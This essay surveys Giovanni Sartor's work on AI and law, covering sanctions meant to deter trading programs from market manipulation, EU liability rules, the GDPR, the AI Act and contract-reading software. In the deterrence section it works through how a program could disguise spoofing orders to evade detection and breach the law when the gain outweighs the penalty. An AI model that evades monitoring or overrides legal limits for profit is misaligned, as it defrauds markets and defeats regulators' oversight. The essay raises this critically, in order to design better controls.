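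Critics reply that real offenders rarely calculate like this, and that it is wrong to use people merely as instruments for deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor accept both criticisms for humans, but argue that neither applies to a program that is built to maximise a score and has no moral rights. They call such a program *machina economica*, after the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economics textbooks.

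Some invented numbers show how the deterrence would work. Suppose that manipulation earns a program 100, which it keeps even if caught, that honest trading earns nothing, and that the authorities catch one manipulation in five. With a sanction S, the program can expect to make

100 − S/5

from manipulating the market. This is negative only if S is above 500. If the law merely required the program's user to compensate victims for a loss of, say, 150, the expected cost would be 30 and manipulation would still pay.

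The example in the paper has the same structure. Manipulation is worth 10 units if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth 9.6 on average, so the program manipulates. A sanction of 100 lowers this to −10.4, and the program trades honestly, though any sanction above 38 would be enough.

Nerantzi and Sartor do not want unlimited sanctions, partly because authorities sometimes accuse the innocent and partly because breaking the law is occasionally justified, as in an emergency. They suggest that a stiff but limited penalty could be an imperfect substitute for moral judgement, since a program would break the law only when the benefit outweighed the penalty. This works badly for the purely self-interested program they concentrate on, which counts only benefits to its user. It would accept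 the penalty to save its user a fortune but not to save a stranger's life.

Nerantzi and Sartor agree that the prohibition could instead be built into the program, which could even reason about exceptions with argument models like Sartor's. They still see advantages in treating sanctions as costs. The program can then weigh profit and compliance in one calculation, and it can still break a contract and pay damages where the law allows that. They also cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose "bad man" obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. They argue that since human law has to work on such people, the law on AI should also work on machines like them. They allow for a mixed design in which homicide is forbidden outright and lesser crimes carry heavy sanctions.

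### Whether the deterrence would work

The proposal depends on a program that predicts the consequences of its actions and counts legal penalties against them. Nerantzi and Sartor concede that such programs were still rare in 2024 and mostly found in laboratories. A system trained by trial and error learns from the rewards its developers give it, and a new statutory penalty does not change those rewards. Even a system that can describe the penalty accurately may ignore it when choosing what to do.

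They would require anyone who deploys such an agent to equip it with a compliance mechanism, where suitable technology exists. This is sensible, but it makes the proposal less novel, because the law would then apply mainly to people. They leave open what criminal liability someone should face for failing to install the mechanism. A project on AI crime at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law goes further and proposes punishing only people who omit the mechanism or delegate carelessly.

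A program that does weigh sanctions could also learn to avoid detection. In the invented example, a sanction of 600 deters because its expected cost is 120. If the program can disguise its orders and halve its risk of being caught, the expected cost falls to 60 and manipulation becomes profitable again. The authorities could raise the sanction above 1,000, but that would make concealment more valuable. Nerantzi and Sartor have no reply to this, because their model assumes that the program can predict the chance of detection but not influence it. That assumption is hard to defend for spoofing, which is a form of deception. The scheme therefore needs monitoring that the program cannot evade, and probably a separate penalty for attempts to evade it.

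It is also doubtful whether a sanction without blame can serve the purpose of criminal law. By convicting, a court tells the victim and the public that someone did wrong. Nerantzi and Sartor agree that criminal law has a "moral voice", but say that a machine cannot respond to it. They therefore keep their scheme separate and leave ordinary criminal law in place for any human who is at fault. This protects the principle that only the guilty deserve punishment, but a program's user who has done nothing wrong may still have to pay a penalty larger than the harm. The scheme is easier to defend as a strict financial charge for using a risky technology than as punishment.

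Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch had considered punishing AI directly in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*. They thought this could deter harm and express condemnation, but rejected it because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would need. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, with wider civil liability if necessary.

### EU liability law in December 2026

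The EU has acted on civil liability. Under its 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer pays for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Emanuilov noted in 2017 that no court had settled whether software counted as a product. He also doubted that makers of systems that keep learning could rely on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

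The revised directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, except free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between defect and damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defence that worried Emanuilov remains available, although member states may restrict it.

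In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

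The revised directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses. It would therefore help someone injured by a defective drone, but not an investor who loses money to a spoofing program.

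## How AI should be held to data protection and fundamental rights

Liability rules compensate people after a system has harmed them, while data protection law applies earlier, by limiting what companies and public offices may do with information about people. The main EU data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament written with Francesca Lagioia of the EUI, Sartor (2020) concluded that AI is compatible with the GDPR and that the law needed no major changes.

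### Training on people and judging people

Most of the study's answers depend on the distinction between training a model on personal data and using the model to draw conclusions about individuals. For example, a bank might train a model on past borrowers' ages, incomes, jobs and repayment records, then use it to estimate the risk that a new applicant will default. One borrower's record hardly changes the model, and the main danger to that borrower is that someone misuses the record. The estimate, however, can lead the bank to refuse the applicant a loan. Sartor and Lagioia therefore want the law to be fairly permissive about training and strict about conclusions on individuals.

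They apply this to purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use them for incompatible ones. AI developers often want to search old data for patterns that nobody had in mind when the data were collected. The study treats training as a statistical use, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible with the original purpose, provided that the developer keeps the data secure and hard to link to individuals. Using the data to judge a person needs a stricter check. An insurer, for example, should not use a patient's medical records in a model that prices that patient's insurance.

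The distinction works less well for groups. If patients contribute genetic data to a model, an employer or insurer could later use the model against other people with the same genes, even though no single record made much difference to it. Sartor and Lagioia acknowledge that the GDPR does not explicitly protect the privacy of groups.

Data minimisation requires organisations to use no more personal data than their purpose needs, whereas machine learning usually benefits from more. The study treats this rule as a test of proportionality, so extra data are acceptable if their benefit outweighs the added risk. An organisation can also comply by replacing names with codes instead of collecting less. Anyone who later re-identified the people in such records would be creating new personal data and would have to meet all the usual conditions. This reading allows for machine learning, but it replaces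 a limit with a balancing test applied by the organisation that wants the data.

### Inferences and automated decisions

According to the study, an estimate that someone will default on a loan is personal data, at least when somebody may act on it, even though that person never gave it to the bank. The case law was less clear. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data. It later held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's data, but that the candidate could not use data protection law to have them corrected.

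Sartor and Lagioia support access to inferences and a limited right to challenge them. If graduates of one university usually have weaker skills, one with top marks should be able to contest a score that reflects only the average. They also recommend a duty to make reasonable inferences, an idea they take from Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. A lender should not use sexual orientation as an input or infer an applicant's ethnicity, and its data and methods should be statistically reliable.

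The study's claim that a trained model contains no personal data is less convincing now, because large language models can memorise and repeat passages about named people. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that regulators cannot assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. A loan model, however, only links features to likelihoods, so it seems reasonable that a borrower can have a record erased but not the model.

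Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask a human to intervene and can contest the result. An organisation cannot avoid the prohibition by adding an employee who approves everything. The study nevertheless expects this to happen often, because a proper review may cost more than the decision is worth to the organisation.

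It was unclear in 2020 whether people could also demand an explanation. One of the GDPR's recitals, introductory passages that guide interpretation, mentions a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not mention this right, but it requires organisations to provide "at least" the safeguards it lists. Sartor and Lagioia thought lawmakers might have left explanations out on purpose, or might have meant "at least" to cover them. They recommended a duty to explain individual decisions as far as technology and cost allow.

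They give the example of a woman with an average income and a mortgage, whose application for a second mortgage fails. She would have succeeded with a much higher income or without the first mortgage. The first mortgage is the useful explanation, because someone with her income would normally have got the loan. They did not expect such explanations to protect many people, since few would have the time or knowledge to use them.

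### What has changed since 2020

The Court of Justice has since strengthened both parts of this protection. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. It based this on the right of access in Article 15, which Sartor and Lagioia had considered very ambiguous.

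The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions based on high-risk systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. Lagioia and Sartor wrote a commentary on it in 2024. The Act also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The 2020 study had called for a public debate on which uses to ban.

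Both laws are being revised. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on a new timetable for the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those rules were due to start on 2 August. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, notes that the agreement keeps the Act's risk-based approach.

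The changes to the GDPR are more contested. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). A coded record could then be personal data for the hospital that holds the key but not for a company with no realistic way of identifying the patient. This resembles the position in the 2020 study that the mere possibility of re-identification should not make every record personal. The Council's presidency removed the new definition from its draft, and France and Poland welcomed this, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). In May 2026 the GDPR proposals had still progressed much less than those on the AI Act.

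### Why consent fails in advertising

Companies often justify using personal data by pointing to the user's consent. *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services* (Sartor, Lagioia and Galli, 2021), another study for the Parliament, argues that relying on consent has not worked for online advertising. Companies collect the data people enter, gather more by tracking them, and calculate or infer further data. They use all this to sort people into segments, and may auction the chance to show someone an advertisement while a page loads. Someone who clicks "accept" can hardly know what will happen to their data.

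Better privacy notices help little, because reading them is usually not worth the time and refusing may mean losing the service. The GDPR presumes that consent is not freely given when a company demands it in exchange for a service that does not need the data. But it does not ban such exchanges, and they remained common.

Sartor and colleagues write that lawmakers can make it easier to refuse consent, or restrict the trade in personal data even when people agree to it. The case for restriction is stronger where the harm extends beyond the person who consents, as when political campaigns use profiles to exploit voters' biases. The EU has since done some of both. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent to combine data from different services. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements and from showing children advertisements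 based on profiling.

Consent can also be the wrong test for a useful system. The 2020 study describes a hypothetical charity that uses software to identify the applicants who most need its help. Applicants cannot freely refuse consent because they would lose the benefit, but the system may still be worth having.

### Software that reads contracts

Software might read contracts for people who accept them without reading them. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) presents a program by a team including Sartor that looks for unfair clauses in the terms of online services. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Consumer organisations can challenge such terms but must first find them in long contracts. CLAUDETTE automates that search and leaves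 the legal assessment to a lawyer.

The team collected 50 contracts from companies such as Facebook, Netflix and Uber, and labelled eight kinds of clause, including those that send disputes to a foreign court, limit the company's liability, or let the company change the terms or close an account on its own initiative. Of 12,011 sentences, 1,032 contained a clause that was at least potentially unfair. The share ranged from 3.3% of sentences in Microsoft's contract to 16.2% in TrueCaller's.

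The researchers tested each method by training the program on 49 of the 50 contracts and checking it on the remaining one, repeating this for every contract. Precision is the share of sentences flagged by the program that the lawyers had also flagged, and recall is the share of the lawyers' flagged sentences that the program found. The F₁ score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
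|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among five classifiers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| One word-based classifier per kind of clause | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

An average contract in the collection has about 21 problematic sentences. At these rates, the best method would find 16 or 17 of them, miss about four and wrongly flag three or four others. This would save a lawyer much of the searching, but a consumer could not assume that an unflagged contract is safe. The public website used the second method in the table, which was slightly less accurate but much more efficient.

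Simple word counts did well because the clauses share stock phrases such as "sole discretion" and "any time". The labels also helped, because the lawyers marked every clause that let a company change its terms as potentially unfair, so for that category the program only had to recognise the topic. Clauses are harder to classify when their fairness depends on context. For example, Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, then exempted people whose local law lets them sue at home. The sentence naming San Francisco looks clearly unfair on its own, but the exemption may make the whole arrangement lawful.

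Unlike the argument models, CLAUDETTE needs labelled examples instead of a formal version of the law. This avoids much of the work of formalisation, but the program cannot produce arguments for its conclusions. According to *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023), Lagioia and colleagues worked on this limitation in 2019 by adding legal reasons for the program's findings.

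### Longer policies for artificial readers

Even a careful reader may learn little from a privacy policy. A company that says it uses data "to improve our service" has told its customers almost nothing. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) cites research in which simplifying policies had almost no effect on what consumers understood.

In the final version of that paper, *Make privacy policies longer and appoint LLM readers!* (2025), Przemysław Pałka, Lagioia, Rūta Liepina, Marco Lippi and Sartor argue that the law should require complete, clearly drafted privacy policies, even very long ones. As long as only humans read policies, lawmakers must choose between complete texts and readable ones. If a language model does the reading, the policy can list every kind of data, purpose and recipient, and the user can ask the model, for example, whether the company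 sells location data.

They drafted policies in this format and tested how well GPT-4 and Llama 2 could answer questions about them. They considered the results good enough to support the change in the law. Current models are far more capable, so the risk that they will misread a policy is less of a concern than it was. But they deliberately wrote the test policies clearly, which a company with something to hide would not do.

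*Assessing Privacy Policies with AI* (2024) raises the possibility that a company that expects its customers to use a language model could choose unusual phrases in its privacy policy that make the model more likely to err. The paper still prefers a fallible model to a person who is too busy to read the policy at all. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) is more cautious and concludes that models cannot yet be an authoritative way to understand a policy.

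If the company that wrote the policy also supplies the assistant, the company can influence which risks the assistant mentions. An independent assistant avoids this conflict of interest, except when users ask about the policy of the company that made it. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* reports that the privacy policies of 11 language model providers average 3,346 words, about 53% more than those for general software in 2019. A long policy is therefore no sign that a company has followed the proposal. Even a user who understands a policy perfectly may still have to accept it or give up the service, so better reading helps regulators and consumer organisations more than it helps individuals.

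### AI for enforcing the AI Act

Regulators may need such help with the AI Act itself. Under the Act, companies run their own compliance systems, while public authorities monitor those systems and can open cases on their own initiative. Micklitz and Sartor (2025), in *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI*, find this structure strikingly complex, with hundreds of national authorities that have to communicate with one another. They suggest considering AI to handle that communication, to manage contacts between the EU and private compliance bodies, and to gather and process information about how companies design and use AI systems.

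The idea extends the aim of CompuLaw, which was to make law part of computing. The experience with CLAUDETTE suggests where it would be safest. An official can check a system that the software flags and discard a false alarm, but nobody will look at a dangerous system that it misses. Authorities would still need random inspections and complaints from the public to find those cases. (A 2026 paper on extracting the Act's obligations with language models is by Galileo Sartor and others, not by Giovanni Sartor.)

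The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. In *GPAI and the AI act*, an editorial in the *BioLaw Journal*, De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor (2025) call these rules a regulatory innovation but describe their application as fragile.

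### Individual rights and the regulation of risk

Sartor also published a chapter in 2024 on *Information technologies and Human Rights*, and the 2020 study explains how such rights relate to AI. Privacy and data protection are fundamental rights that support others, including dignity, freedom of thought and protection from discrimination. Under these fundamental rights, the GDPR gives individuals specific rights, such as access and erasure, which they have to exercise themselves.

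Sartor and Lagioia think these rights need support from a different kind of law, similar to food safety or environmental regulation. People should not have to inspect every algorithm that affects them, just as shoppers do not have to test their own food for bacteria. Organisations should assess and reduce risks beforehand, and the largest should do more because they can cause more harm and can better afford precautions. Sartor and Lagioia also want civil society to have its own AI tools for detecting abuses, which is the purpose of CLAUDETTE.

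EU Agenda's *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* argues that the GDPR will put European companies at a disadvantage against competitors in North America and Asia while doing little for consumers, and calls for reform. Sartor and Lagioia partly agree, warning that vague rules and heavy fines may keep small companies out of new ventures. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), which summarizes their proposals, adds that big companies may exploit the same vagueness.

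They disagree about the remedy. Sartor and Lagioia expected detailed guidance from regulators to remove most of the uncertainty without weakening anyone's rights. That depends on regulators giving the guidance and on courts agreeing with it, and a small company cannot safely build a product on an interpretation that either may reject. Amending the law would settle some questions sooner, but narrowing the definition of personal data would also remove some records from the GDPR's scope, and people would lose the rights it gives them over those records.
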